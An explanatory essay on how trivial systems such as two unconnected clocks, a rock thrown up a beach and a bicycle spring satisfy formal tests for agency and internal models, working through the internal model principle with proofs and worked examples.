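# Trivial systems as counterexamples to formal tests for agency

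## What is a formal test for agency, and what counts as a counterexample?

A formal test for agency is a mathematical condition that a theory proposes for identifying agents, controllers or goal-directed systems. Two unconnected clocks in different towns that both show the right time satisfy the conditions of the internal model principle, a theorem of control theory. By the theorem's definitions, each clock models the other, although neither controls anything.

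A trivial system is one that passes a formal test for agency but steers nothing by any ordinary standard. Such systems exist for tests drawn from cybernetics (the study of feedback and control that took shape in the 1940s), the free energy principle (a theory that brains and living things keep their own surprise low), theories of optimisation, and Daniel Dennett's intentional stance (the idea that we may treat a thing as an agent wherever doing so helps us understand its behaviour).

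### Why anyone wants a formal test

Economics textbooks label the agents, but *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that agents are harder to identify elsewhere. People can be almost perfectly agentic in one setting and as easy to manipulate as tools in another, and a machine-learning system may consist entirely of parts that are not agents. An object can also produce an outcome by luck. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as much as possible, but nobody would say that it was trying to. Kenton and colleagues want a definition that excludes the rock and that researchers can apply to experimental data. Their motive is safety, since a system that competently pursues a goal may do harm in conditions its designers did not foresee. According to *Defining agents*, a page from the wiki of the research group Dovetail, a good criterion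 would also show where in a larger system the agent is, and so perhaps where the system represents its values.

A test can also serve as the premise of a theorem. A selection theorem shows that systems selected for some behaviour must have some internal structure. The selection need not be biological. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples of an AI researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others, and of market traders who thrive or go bankrupt. Such theorems might settle questions that theorists otherwise settle by assumption, such as what sort of thing a goal is. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*, which set out the programme, notes that some models define utility over the outcomes of bets and others over states of the world, while human goals seem to concern hidden variables in people's own models of the world.

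The best-known open question in the programme, the agent-like structure problem, is whether agent-like behaviour implies an internal world model and search process. Dovetail's page on the *Agent structure problem* traces the idea within this field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant and calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Wentworth (2022) gives the fullest statement in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, using a formulation by Thomas Kwa, who sponsored a $5,000 prize for a precise theorem. The hope is to prove that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small portion of their possible states, then it very likely has a world model and a search process inside. This probability should approach 1 as the system grows larger or optimises harder.

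In the conclusion, "search process" and "world model" both refer to parts of a mechanism. Wentworth defines a search process as a subsystem that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range of them, and returns a plan. Apart from random noise, it must interact with the rest of the system only through that goal and plan, but it need not list every possible action. A world model is also a separable part, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process, though Wentworth leaves open what the queries look like. Proving that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts is not enough.

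A system can behave like an agent without having the structure of one. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, imagines a giant look-up table with an entry for every possible sequence of observations. Such a table can copy the behaviour of any successful agent without any planning. Similarly, the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit of a maze without loops, and following it requires no plan. Altair proposes testing systems in a diverse class of environments and capping the length of their descriptions, because a table grows exponentially with the time it has to cover. He adds that a proof that non-agents can perform robustly well would be as exciting as a theorem showing that they can't.

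Some theorems of roughly this kind now exist. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a proof that goal-directed agents must acquire a predictive model of their environment to reach a given degree of flexibility. That result covered only deterministic agents that can observe their whole environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents its results as selection theorems for decisions under uncertainty. In the setting of the 2025 paper, an outsider reconstructs the model by querying the agent as a black box. This is strong evidence that the agent contains the information somewhere, but it doesn't show that the model is a separable part of the agent, as Wentworth requires.

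The "if" clause of every selection theorem works as a test for agency. If clocks and rocks satisfy that clause, the theorem may be true without showing anything specific to agents.

### A thermostat and the shared vocabulary

A room thermostat is a useful standard of comparison because it plainly controls something. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses one that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. Suppose the room warms by one degree per time step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each change, the thermostat turns the heater on if the room is at 20 °C or below, turns it off if the room is at 24 °C or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

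The thermostat is the *controller* and the room is the *environment*, a word that covers everything else in the description. The *state* of the environment is the temperature, s, and the state of the controller is its setting, w. Together they make a joint state x = (s, w), for instance (22, on). The *joint dynamics* are the single rule, written α, that takes each joint state to the next:

x(t+1) = α(x(t)), so that α(22, on) = (23, on) and α(23, on) = (24, off).

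The *good set*, K, contains the joint states that count as success, which here are all those with a temperature from 19 to 25. Virgo and colleagues stress that an observer, perhaps the device's designer, chooses K, and that it is not a physical property of the thermostat.

A system in the good set K can still leave it. From (19, off), for example, the room drops to 18. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside (Virgo and colleagues say "forward-closed"). In the example, the room climbs from 20 to 24 with the heater on, falls back to 20 with it off, and repeats. The eight joint states in this cycle form an invariant set inside K. Virgo and colleagues call a controller a good regulator if K contains at least one non-empty invariant set. The example also has a larger one, which contains all fourteen good states except (19, off) and (25, on), the only two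 that lead out of K.

A system is *autonomous* if its next state depends only on its own current state. A clock is autonomous, but the thermostat is not, because its next setting also depends on the room temperature. If the heater is on, it stays on at 22 °C and turns off at 23 °C. An *injective map* never sends two different states to the same state. The map from the joint state to the thermostat's setting is not injective, because it sends both (22, on) and (23, on) to "on", so the setting doesn't determine the temperature. The internal model principle, a theorem about controllers, assumes that the controller is autonomous within the good set and derives an injective map. On this description, the theorem doesn't apply to a working thermostat, even though two unconnected clocks satisfy it.

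*Coarse-graining* means treating several detailed states as one. This can discard too much information. If we merge all temperatures from 19 to 25 into the single state "comfortable", the pair (comfortable, on) no longer determines the next state, since the heater sometimes stays on and sometimes goes off. Coarse-graining can also make two systems match trivially. Harwood (2025), in *The Internal Model Principle*, observes that anyone may coarse-grain a controller and its environment until each has just one state, which makes them match perfectly but meaninglessly. The theorem restricts which coarse-grainings are allowed, and much of the dispute over the theorem is about how well this restriction works.

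An *intervention* sets a variable from outside to see what else changes. If we set the room to 18 °C with the heater off, the thermostat brings it back into its cycle within a few steps. If we jam the switch on, the room keeps warming. So the room and the thermostat influence each other, and the thermostat's influence tends to restore the good set. We can't infer any of this from the fact that a rule α exists. Harwood notes that the formal setting of the principle contains no explicit action by the controller, and that α bundles together any effects in either direction. Even two unconnected things have joint dynamics, since we can write their separate rules side by side.

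Even the thermostat is only a borderline agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching as before and so cool a room that was already cold. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat alone as an agent, though they do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently for such a heater. The thermostat is therefore a safer standard for control than for agency.

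The term *internal model* has no shared definition. It refers to what a controller must contain or mirror of its environment, and theories differ on what that is.

### What a trivial system can refute

The two clocks do not refute the proof of the internal model principle, because they satisfy both the theorem's assumptions and its conclusion. To refute it, a system would have to satisfy the assumptions and violate the conclusion. The principle is also broad by design. Wonham (2018), who developed it, commends its abstract setting as "universal and readily specialized". A reader of Harwood's exposition complained that the theorem seemed to assume what it set out to prove. Harwood largely agreed, and replied that the further claim, that the assumptions hold naturally of real controllers at work, is empirical.

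The clocks are relevant to a definition. Suppose a controller is said to have an internal model whenever it meets conditions A and B. A single system that meets both but has no model shows that the conditions are not sufficient. Whether the system really has no model is a judgement made outside the mathematics, and a defender of the definition can dispute it. The judgement is easy for a rock but harder for systems that are more like thermostats.

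The triviality objection mostly undermines what people infer about agents from the internal model principle. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, the philosopher Imran Thobani collects examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics that cite the principle, or its forerunner the good regulator theorem, as proof or strong evidence that a brain or a robot needs an internal model. In one of them, a 2013 article by Seligman, Railton and colleagues, "internal model" means a model that can simulate possible futures. The theorems prove something much weaker. If a rock can have an "internal model" in this weaker sense, then a proof that brains have one does not support the claim that brains simulate possible futures. That claim may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

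A conjecture is more vulnerable than a theorem because a single trivial system could show it to be false. In the discussion under Wentworth's essay, one reader proposed a black hole, which draws distant matter into a small region and contains nothing resembling a search process. According to another reply, a counterexample might suffice in principle, but many would probably reveal a gap in the wording of the problem and leave the underlying idea intact. Wentworth sets a higher bar for disproof than for proof. A proof may use any one framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks. The higher bar makes some sense because nobody has yet stated the conjecture precisely. However, it lets defenders respond to each awkward case by amending the premise, and a conjecture that survives only in this way has not gained much support.

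### Triviality arguments and the replies to them

Thobani describes the general form of the objection as a triviality argument, which shows that a proposed definition of a concept covers many cases it should exclude as well as the intended ones. Critics in the philosophy of computation make this kind of argument when they object that almost anything computes if a mapping between formal states and physical states is enough for computing. The main device in Thobani's own argument, coarse-graining a system's states to fit a target, comes from that debate.

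Thobani lists three ways to respond. We can reject the definition and look for a better one, reject the concept because it is no longer useful, or accept the odd cases and whatever follows from them. He chooses the first because he thinks a stronger definition is available, one that requires a model to make predictions an agent can use to guide its actions.

It can be reasonable to accept that a trivial system passes a test. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if physical systems implement an unlimited number of computations, the claim that a system implements a particular one can still have content, relative to a contextually salient way of regarding the system. Virgo and colleagues take a similar position on models. They hold that an observer can interpret every good regulator, even a doorstop, as having a model, but that some of these models are trivial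 and not worth taking seriously.

Which response is reasonable depends on what the test is for. It is acceptable for a doorstop to have a trivial model if the goal is to determine what an observer may consistently attribute to a system, but a theory used to find the dangerous agents among many AI systems must also provide a way to tell trivial models from serious ones.

### Trivial systems by pattern of influence

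Interventions reveal differences in how trivial systems connect to their environment. The table groups these systems by the influence between system and environment, with a separate row for systems that have no changing state.

| Pattern | Example | Theory in question |
|---|---|---|
| No influence either way | Two clocks in different towns | Internal model principle |
| Inward only | A rock that a wave throws up a beach | Internal model principle |
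| Both ways, without control | Two pendulum clocks on one beam, which nudge each other into step | Free energy principle |
| No changing state | A doorstop | Good regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues |

A change to the test that excludes the system in one row may not exclude the system in the next. If we require the environment to affect the controller, we exclude the two separate clocks but not the rock, because the wave moved it. If we also require the controller to affect the environment, we exclude the rock, but the pendulum clocks still pass because each pushes the other. The doorstop affects the door, which would swing shut without it, but the doorstop has no state that could change in response to the door.

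## How do two unconnected clocks satisfy the internal model principle?

The internal model principle began as a result about regulators, devices that hold a quantity at a set value or make it follow a changing signal. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, and Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, proved it for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. If a regulator works perfectly and continues to do so after small changes in the system's parameters, it must feed back a measurement of the quantity it regulates, and the feedback path must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and the signal to follow.

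The integrator in a heater's controller is an example of such a copy. It keeps a running total of past errors and sets the heater's power from that total. If a room needs about 1 kW of heating to stay at 20 °C, a heater without an integrator that delivers 0.5 kW for each degree the room is too cold reaches 1 kW only when the room is about 2 degrees too cold, so the room settles near 18 °C. A heater that responds ten times as strongly leaves an error of about 0.2 degrees, and no finite response removes the error, so engineers add an integrator. When the room reaches 20 °C, the error is zero, the total stops changing and the heater stays at the power it has reached.

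*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives the integrator as the familiar example of an internal model. The set temperature r is constant, so r(t+1) = r(t). While the error is zero, the integrator's running total z follows the same rule, z(t+1) = z(t). To follow a sine wave without error, a controller would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency.

*Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) dropped the linear equations and stated the result for abstract automata, which are sets of states with a rule for moving from one state to the next. *Internal Models in Control, Biology and Neuroscience* (Huang, Isidori and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial that Wonham co-wrote, closes with the abstract theory and describes it as applying to a large class of systems. The class is large because the basic abstract version doesn't require a heater,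 an error signal or any physical connection between the controller and anything else.

### The conditions and the proof

As with the thermostat, X is the set of joint states and α is the rule that takes each joint state to the next. The map γ reads off the controller's state, so γ(s, w) = w, and W is the set of controller states. K is the good set, and X⁺ is a set of states inside K. The theorem has four conditions:

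- Invariance: if x is in X⁺, then α(x) is in X⁺ too.
- Coverage: every controller state in W occurs somewhere in K.
- Feedback: if two joint states x and y in K have the same controller state, their successors also have the same controller state. In symbols, if γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).
- Detectability: two different joint states in X⁺ eventually produce different controller states. In symbols, if γ(αⁿ(x)) = γ(αⁿ(y)) for every n = 0, 1, 2, …, then x = y. Here αⁿ means α applied n times.

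Coverage is mostly bookkeeping. A controller may have many other states, but the theorem concerns only those that occur when things are going well.

The feedback condition requires the controller to be autonomous throughout K, which makes its name confusing. The name comes from how engineers picture the controller: it receives only the error, so it receives nothing while the error is zero. Wonham quotes Mark Twain's teacher on the Mississippi, who told Twain that a pilot learns the river's shape so well that he can steer by the shape in his head and ignore the one he sees.

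Detectability holds if an observer who knows α and γ could identify the joint state in X⁺ from which the system started by watching the controller's states for ever and nothing else. Where it fails, we can merge the joint states that the observer can't tell apart and try again, which is how the theorem restricts coarse-graining.

Thobani explains why feedback and detectability are compatible, even though feedback cuts the controller off from its environment and detectability requires the controller's states to carry information about that environment. Error signals can supply the information early on, before regulation is perfect, and the controller can then run without further input.

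The proof that γ is injective on X⁺ takes four steps.

1. Suppose that x and y are in X⁺ and have the same controller state, so γ(x) = γ(y).
2. Both lie in K, so by the feedback condition their successors have the same controller state: γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).
3. By invariance, those successors are still in X⁺ and therefore in K. The feedback condition applies again, and then again, so the controller states agree at every later step.
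4. By detectability, x = y.

The feedback condition also gives the controller its own update rule, ᾱ. We define ᾱ(w) as the controller state that results from applying α to any good state x whose controller state is w. The condition guarantees that every such x gives the same result. So ᾱ(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K, which means that reading off the controller state and then updating it gives the same result as updating the whole system and then reading off the controller state.

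Here, "internal model" means only that the controller runs by its own rule and that each of its states goes with exactly one joint state in X⁺. Someone with a table of these matching states can read the controller's state, look up the environment's state, and predict both from then on. The controller need not contain or use such a table. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that a model of this kind is a map between two systems and belongs to a designer's or theorist's description of them. They contrast it with an internal model in the more usual sense, a mechanism that is part of the controller.

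### Two clocks and 144 joint states

Put one clock in Aberystwyth, on the west coast of Wales, and another in Brighton, on the south coast of England. Each has only an hour hand, which jumps forward once an hour, and we write 12 o'clock as 0. The Aberystwyth clock will be the controller and the Brighton clock the environment, although the opposite choice would work just as well. In a joint state (s, w), Brighton comes first. There are 12 × 12 = 144 joint states, with

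α(s, w) = (s + 1, w + 1) and γ(s, w) = w,

where 11 + 1 counts as 0. Both numbers rise by one each hour, so the offset w − s never changes. The 144 joint states therefore fall into 12 classes, one for each offset. Each class is a cycle of 12 states that the pair never leaves.

Let K and X⁺ both be the class with offset 0, in which the clocks agree. From (11, 11) the pair moves to (0, 0), and any other (h, h) moves to (h + 1, h + 1), so the set is invariant. All twelve Aberystwyth readings occur in it. The next Aberystwyth reading is always the current one plus one, whatever Brighton shows, so the feedback condition holds. Any two different states in K, such as (4, 4) and (7, 7), have different Aberystwyth readings, so detectability holds without any waiting. It follows that γ is injective on X⁺, with ᾱ(w) = w + 1. Within this set, for example, Brighton must read 7 whenever Aberystwyth does.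 By the theorem's definition, the Aberystwyth clock has an internal model of the Brighton clock.

Now suppose that the Aberystwyth clock is three hours fast. If we take K to be the class with offset 3, which contains (4, 7) and (11, 2), all the conditions still hold. A reading of 7 in Aberystwyth now means that Brighton shows 4. The fast clock shows the wrong time, but by this definition it is as good a model of the Brighton clock as the correct one. The conditions would exclude it only if we chose a good set that did so, and the theorem doesn't specify which good set to choose.

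Detectability fails if we take all 144 states together as X⁺, although this set is invariant and the feedback condition still holds. The Aberystwyth clock shows 7, 8, 9 and so on for ever whether the two clocks start from (7, 7) or (4, 7), even though the Brighton readings in these two cases are three hours apart. Any set that contains more than one class fails for the same reason. An invariant set of the two clocks must consist of whole classes, so there are 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 non-empty invariant sets, and only the 12 single classes are detectable.

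So we can tell the hour in Brighton from the Aberystwyth clock only if we already know the offset. We supply that knowledge when we choose the set of states. In a working controller, a physical connection would have to supply it. Strictly, only the choice of X⁺ matters. K could contain all 144 states, in which case nothing would count as failure, and the theorem would still apply to any single class inside it.

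Merging the states that the Aberystwyth readings can't distinguish restores detectability. The 144 states become 12, each containing every possible Brighton hour. The map γ is injective on these merged states, but they no longer specify the Brighton hour, so the only correspondence left is between the Aberystwyth clock and itself.

In Baltieri and colleagues' terms, the Aberystwyth clock is a trivial model of the full set of 144 states. They define a model as a dynamics-preserving map from one system onto another, possibly simpler one, and the map may lose information. A model is trivial if the first system splits into two parts with separate update rules, one of which is the model, so that knowing one part reveals nothing about the other. They accept that their definition of a model includes such cases and remark that any good definition has trivial instances.

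Baltieri and colleagues also prove that wherever the principle yields an internal model, an observer can consistently interpret the controller as doing a simple form of Bayesian filtering, which means revising beliefs about a hidden state as evidence comes in. Here a belief is a set of states that remain possible, without probabilities. If we consider only the agreeing states, we attribute to the Aberystwyth clock at 7 the belief that Brighton shows 7, but if we allow all 144 states, we attribute only the belief that Brighton shows some hour. The Brighton clock cannot alter either belief, because no signal from it reaches Aberystwyth. They find the same limitation in every case the principle covers, with the belief changing over time but never in response to an observation.

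### Moving a hand, and a tracker that recovers

Suppose both clocks show 7, and someone in Brighton turns the hand forward to 10. The joint state becomes (10, 7), then (11, 8) an hour later, and returns to (10, 7) after twelve hours. The clocks never realign, because α preserves every offset. Anyone who still uses the old table to infer the time in Brighton will be permanently three hours out. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only inside the set X⁺, because (10, 7) lies outside it. It does show that the clocks agreed because someone set them that way, and that neither clock does anything to maintain the agreement.

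Compare a tracker that pursues a moving target around a ring of 12 squares. The target always moves one square to the right. The tracker stays where it is until the target reaches its square, and from then on it moves along with the target. With i for the target's square and j for the tracker's, the rule is

α(i, j) = (i + 1, j + 1) if i = j, and α(i, j) = (i + 1, j) if i ≠ j.

The good set contains the 12 states in which i = j. The table shows both systems after the same disturbance, with the Brighton clock or the target first in each pair.

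| Steps after the disturbance | Two clocks | Target and tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 7) | (10, 7) |
| 1 | (11, 8) | (11, 7) |
| 2 | (0, 9) | (0, 7) |
| 9 | (7, 4) | (7, 7) |
| 10 | (8, 5) | (8, 8) |

The tracker recovers from any starting position within 11 steps. It also fits the engineer's picture behind the feedback condition, because the target's position affects it only when there is an error to correct. Inside the good set, the tracker's next square depends only on its current one. Outside the good set, it also depends on the target's position. For example, from (7, 7) the tracker moves to square 8, but from (4, 7) it stays on square 7.

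On the 12 agreeing states, though, the two systems are identical. They have the same α and γ, so the theorem gives the same result for both. They differ only on the other 132 states, and none of the four conditions depends on what happens there.

In his 2018 note, Wonham adds a condition he calls internal stability, which requires the system to reach the invariant set from every initial state and stay there. The tracker meets this condition. The clocks fail it, because from 132 of their 144 states they never reach agreement. We can't make them pass by including only the 12 agreeing states, at least in Wonham's set-up, where X contains every combination of the parts' states. The clocks are therefore a counterexample to the version of the definition of a model that requires only an invariant set, but they don't satisfy the assumptions of the 2018 version.

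Thobani's paraphrase of internal stability leaves out the convergence from every starting point. It requires only that the state of the outside world fully determine the states of the other parts. Two clocks that agree meet that requirement, since the time on the Brighton clock determines the time on the Aberystwyth clock.

Baltieri and colleagues keep the convergence requirement in their reconstruction. The only set of joint states that the clocks reach from every start is the whole set of 144, so the general theorem applies only if all 144 count as good, and the model it then gives is the trivial one. To recover the usual form of the principle, due to Hepburn and Wonham, in which the controller models the environment specifically, they need a further assumption that each environment state corresponds to exactly one joint state. The tracker satisfies this assumption once it has caught up,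 but the clocks don't, because 7 in Brighton corresponds to twelve joint states. Baltieri and colleagues consider the assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice.

Convergence excludes the clocks, but it doesn't require the controller to affect its environment. The target on the ring moves the same way whether or not the tracker is there. This may not be a problem, since a telescope mount that follows a star has no effect on the star but is still a control system, because it controls where the telescope points. Wonham separates the outside world from the plant, the thing the controller acts on, and compares the outside world to an orchestra and the controller and plant to "an attentive but passive audience". On the ring, the tracker's own position takes the place of the plant. The tracker controls its distance from the target by moving itself, which is a real form of control, though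 much weaker than controlling the environment.

### A clock that misses ticks

The example so far assumes that the clocks never err. Suppose instead that the Brighton clock misses a tick with probability 0.01 each hour, independently of earlier hours. The chance that it misses none in n hours is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 79% for a day and 18% for a week. Each missed tick shifts the pair into a neighbouring class, and it takes twelve missed ticks to bring the clocks back into agreement. In the long run every offset is equally likely, so the clocks agree about one hour in twelve, as often as they would if the Aberystwyth clock had stopped.

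The same fault disrupts the tracker much less. If the target misses a step while the two are together, the tracker moves one square ahead and waits there. The target usually catches up at the next step, so the two share a square about 99% of the time. If the tracker misses steps instead, it has to wait for the target to come round again, but they are still together about 90% of the time.

The theorem covers neither case, because α has to give exactly one successor for each joint state. A better proof wouldn't solve this, because a deterministic controller that runs without input can't stay matched to an environment that changes at random. The controller would have to take in information about each disturbance as it happens, and then it would no longer be autonomous. Baltieri and colleagues object to the feedback condition for this reason. A controller that has to keep a noisy quantity within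 a margin around its target must respond to the noise while it is still inside the good set. The thermostat breaks the condition for a similar reason.

A defender can reply that the condition is an idealisation. In many real control systems the error only approaches zero over time, so we might treat small errors as zero and an almost autonomous controller as autonomous. This is reasonable for a heater that settles close to 20 °C. It is riskier for chaotic systems, where a small error may later grow large, and it doesn't help with controllers that keep correcting themselves from observation. As it stands, the condition excludes many controllers that depend on observation, even though it admits two unconnected clocks.

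### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

The definition of an internal model has two parts, autonomy and injectivity. Thobani notes that autonomy follows trivially from the assumptions of feedback and perfect regulation, so only injectivity remains to be proved. But on an invariant set, injectivity is equivalent to feedback and detectability together. The proof above shows that feedback and detectability imply injectivity. For the converse, suppose that γ is injective on X⁺. Then two states of X⁺ with the same controller state are identical, so they have the same future, which gives the feedback condition on X⁺. Two states that always produce the same readings produce the same reading now, so they are also identical, which gives detectability.

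We can therefore restate the theorem with a single assumption. If γ is injective on an invariant set X⁺, then there is exactly one rule ᾱ on the controller states that occur there such that ᾱ(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)). We apply the rule by going from the controller state back to the one joint state it belongs to, applying α, and reading off the new controller state. In this form, the theorem is the general fact that if every state of a system has a different label, we can write the system's dynamics in terms of the labels.

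The restated version applies even when there is no second system. Imagine a traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red. Let γ number the colours 1, 2 and 3, in that order. No two colours share a number, so the assumption holds, and ᾱ takes 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. By the definition, the numbering contains an internal model of the traffic light, though all we have done is rename its states. We also had to know the light's dynamics to work out ᾱ, so we can't learn anything new about the light from the "model".

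The complaint that the theorem assumes its conclusion is therefore largely right about the basic abstract version. The reply that real controllers naturally satisfy its assumptions has some merit, because engineers may be able to tell that a controller receives only an error signal long before they know whether its states match those of the outside world one to one. The theorem is then useful to them. But the thermostat shows that not every controller satisfies the assumptions.

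Wonham gives a better answer in a second, stronger form of the principle, which derives the feedback condition from robustness. He lets the parameters of the environment, the controller and the plant vary, and requires perfect regulation and a stable, detectable system at every setting. He also assumes that the variation is rich enough that, for any given state of the outside world, changing the environment's and the plant's parameters can put those two parts into any of their possible states. The controller's next state stays the same through all these changes as long as its own parameters do, so it can't depend on the state of the environment or the plant, only on the controller's current state.

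This version doesn't assume autonomy, so it is less open to the charge of circularity. The two clocks don't satisfy it because they do not have the required stability at any setting. But it does assume rich variation, which Wonham calls crucial, and anyone citing the theorem as evidence about a brain or a robot would first have to defend that assumption for the system in question.

None of this casts doubt on the proofs, and the linear version of the principle describes regulators that engineers build. An integrator contains a copy of the rule for a constant signal, and a designer who wants zero error at a constant set temperature, even after small changes in the room or the heater, has good reason to include one. The integrator's running total also sets the heater's power, which changes the temperature of the room. The abstract version's definition of an internal model requires the matching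 rule but not this effect on the room, so a clock in Aberystwyth can satisfy it.

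## How can a rock on a beach count as a model of the waves?

The clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton agree only because someone set them to the same time. A defender of the internal model principle could dismiss this example for that reason, since a working controller comes to match its environment through some physical connection. Thobani, in *Synthese* in 2024, gives two examples with such a connection. In one, the spring in a bicycle's suspension follows the ground under the wheel at every moment. In the other, a wave throws a rock up a beach once, and no later wave affects it.

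Thobani keeps Wonham's division into outside world, controller and plant. He also keeps the two criteria for an internal model, which are autonomy and an injective map. In his version, the map runs from the states of the outside world to the states of the controller.

### A spring that follows the ground

In the bicycle example, the outside world is the terrain under the front wheel. Its state is (H, ΔH), where H is the height of the ground and ΔH is the change in that height before the next time step. The plant is the bicycle frame, and its state ΔD is the change in the frame's height. The controller is the spring, and its state (L, ΔL) is its length and the change in its length. The system is in a good state when ΔD = 0, which Thobani takes to happen exactly when the ground is level.

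He then gives the terrain a rule:

H(t+1) = H(t) + ΔH(t)

ΔH(t+1) = ΔH(t)/2 if |ΔH(t)| ≥ 0.1, and 0 otherwise.

Each rise is half as large as the one before, until the ground levels off. Thobani assumes that the height H of the ground determines the force on the spring, that the force determines the spring's length L, and that each height gives a different length. Suppose, for example, that L = 20 − H/2, with all lengths in centimetres.

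| Step | H | ΔH | L | ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 19 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 18.8 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 18.7 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 18.65 | −0.025 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 0 | 18.625 | 0 |

The spring meets both criteria. Every terrain state has its own spring state, so the map is injective. The spring also has an update rule that doesn't involve the ground: add ΔL to L, then halve ΔL if its size is at least 0.05 and otherwise set it to zero. Anyone who knows this rule can compute the later rows of spring states from the first without looking at the terrain.

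Thobani also checks the four assumptions of the theorem, as he states them:

- Internal stability: the state of the terrain determines the states of the spring and the frame.
- Detectability: we can work out the initial height and slope of the ground from the sequence of spring states.
- Perfect regulation: the ground eventually levels off, and from then on the system stays in a good state.
- Error feedback: if we define the error signal as the change in force on the spring, the signal is zero exactly when the ground is level, so the spring receives no error signal in a good state.

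Unlike the two clocks, the bicycle also meets Wonham's requirement that the system reach the invariant set from every starting point. If someone squeezes the spring and lets go, it returns to the length that fits the ground, and the ground levels off wherever the ride begins.

One of Thobani's physical assumptions is doubtful. A real suspension spring carries the same weight on a plateau as in a valley, so it settles to the same length in both places. We can avoid this problem by fixing the top of the spring to a rail and rolling the terrain along underneath. The spring's length is then the gap between the rail and the ground, and the wheel can replace the frame as the plant. The argument works equally well with this device, although it is more a gauge than a bicycle.

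The spring also contributes nothing to the regulation. The frame is level exactly when the ground is, and it would be level at the same moments if a rigid bar replaced the spring. The assumption of perfect regulation requires only that the outcome is eventually good, whether or not the controller helped bring it about.

### Why the spring cannot run without the ground

Thobani gives two reasons for denying that the spring is a model of the terrain. The spring doesn't use the correspondence to predict anything or to determine its own next state, because the correspondence is a by-product of the ground pushing on it. The spring also can't run offline, without input from the terrain. If we lift the wheel, the spring extends to its natural length and stays there, however the terrain changes. A person could infer the present height of the ground from the spring's length, but couldn't use the spring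 to simulate the ground ahead.

Someone could use the spring's update rule to calculate the ground ahead, but then the prediction would come from the calculation, not the spring. The update rule also describes the spring only while the terrain obeys the halving rule. If there is a brick on the path, the spring responds to the brick instead of following the rule. The principle's definition of "autonomous" doesn't specify what causes one controller state to follow another, so the spring counts as autonomous even though the ground causes every change in it.

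An obvious repair is to require that the outside world have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. This excludes the spring, because even level ground has to keep pressing on it to hold it at its length. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle in support of internal models don't check this stricter condition. The condition looks false in many of their cases. For example, a brain that keeps a body upright receives signals from the inner ear even when the body is perfectly balanced.

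His more serious reply is that the repair doesn't work, because a rock can satisfy the stricter condition.

### A rock with a clock and a record

Waves reach a beach at regular intervals, alternating between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock up the beach, out of reach of all later waves. If the first wave is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where it stays. The rock also contains a clock, such as a radioactive material whose decay shows how much time has passed.

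The example is simplest if one wave arrives each hour and the clock shows only whether the number of hours since the first wave is even or odd. The rock then has four possible states.

| Hours since first wave | Rock's location | First wave | Wave now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Beach | High | High |
| Odd | Beach | High | Low |
| Even | Seabed | Low | Low |
| Odd | Seabed | Low | High |

The rock's four states can be coarse-grained into two. P merges (even, beach) and (odd, seabed), and Q merges the other two. The rock is in P whenever the wave is high and in Q whenever the wave is low, so the map from waves to merged rock states is injective. The rock is always in Q an hour after P, and in P an hour after Q, so the merged states have their own update rule. By the principle's definition, the rock has an internal model of the waves.

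No wave after the first affects the rock, so the stricter condition doesn't exclude it. Unlike the clocks, the rock also has a location that records how the waves began.

Thobani shows that the same construction works for any environment with a deterministic rule. The controller needs a clock, whose state i(t) is different at every time t, and a record j, which the environment's initial state E(0) fixes permanently. Different initial states must leave different records. The pair (i(t), j) then determines the environment's state at time t in three steps:

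1. The clock state i(t) gives the time t.
2. The record j gives the initial state E(0).
3. Applying the environment's rule t times to E(0) gives E(t).

Thobani merges two controller states if and only if they go with the same environment state. Each environment state then has exactly one merged controller state, so the map is injective. The merged states also inherit an update rule, because if two controller states go with the same environment state now, their successors will also go with the same environment state and so are merged too.

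In a ring of ten lamps, each lamp takes on its left-hand neighbour's state, on or off, every second. The lamps have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible starting patterns, and each pattern would leave a single scratch on a rock at a different one of 1,024 positions. The lamps return to their starting pattern every ten seconds, so a clock that counts from 0 to 9 is enough to keep time. The scratch and the clock together have 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 states, and each lamp pattern goes with exactly ten of them. Once we merge each group of ten, the scratched rock counts as a model of the lamps. If an environment can start in only one way, any clock counts as a model of it, even without a scratch.

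### How much the rock shows

Thobani shows only that the rock meets the two criteria. For the bicycle, he also names a good set and checks the theorem's four assumptions. Both systems are therefore counterexamples to the definition of an internal model. A system must also satisfy those assumptions to fall within the scope of the theorem as he states it, and he shows this only for the bicycle.

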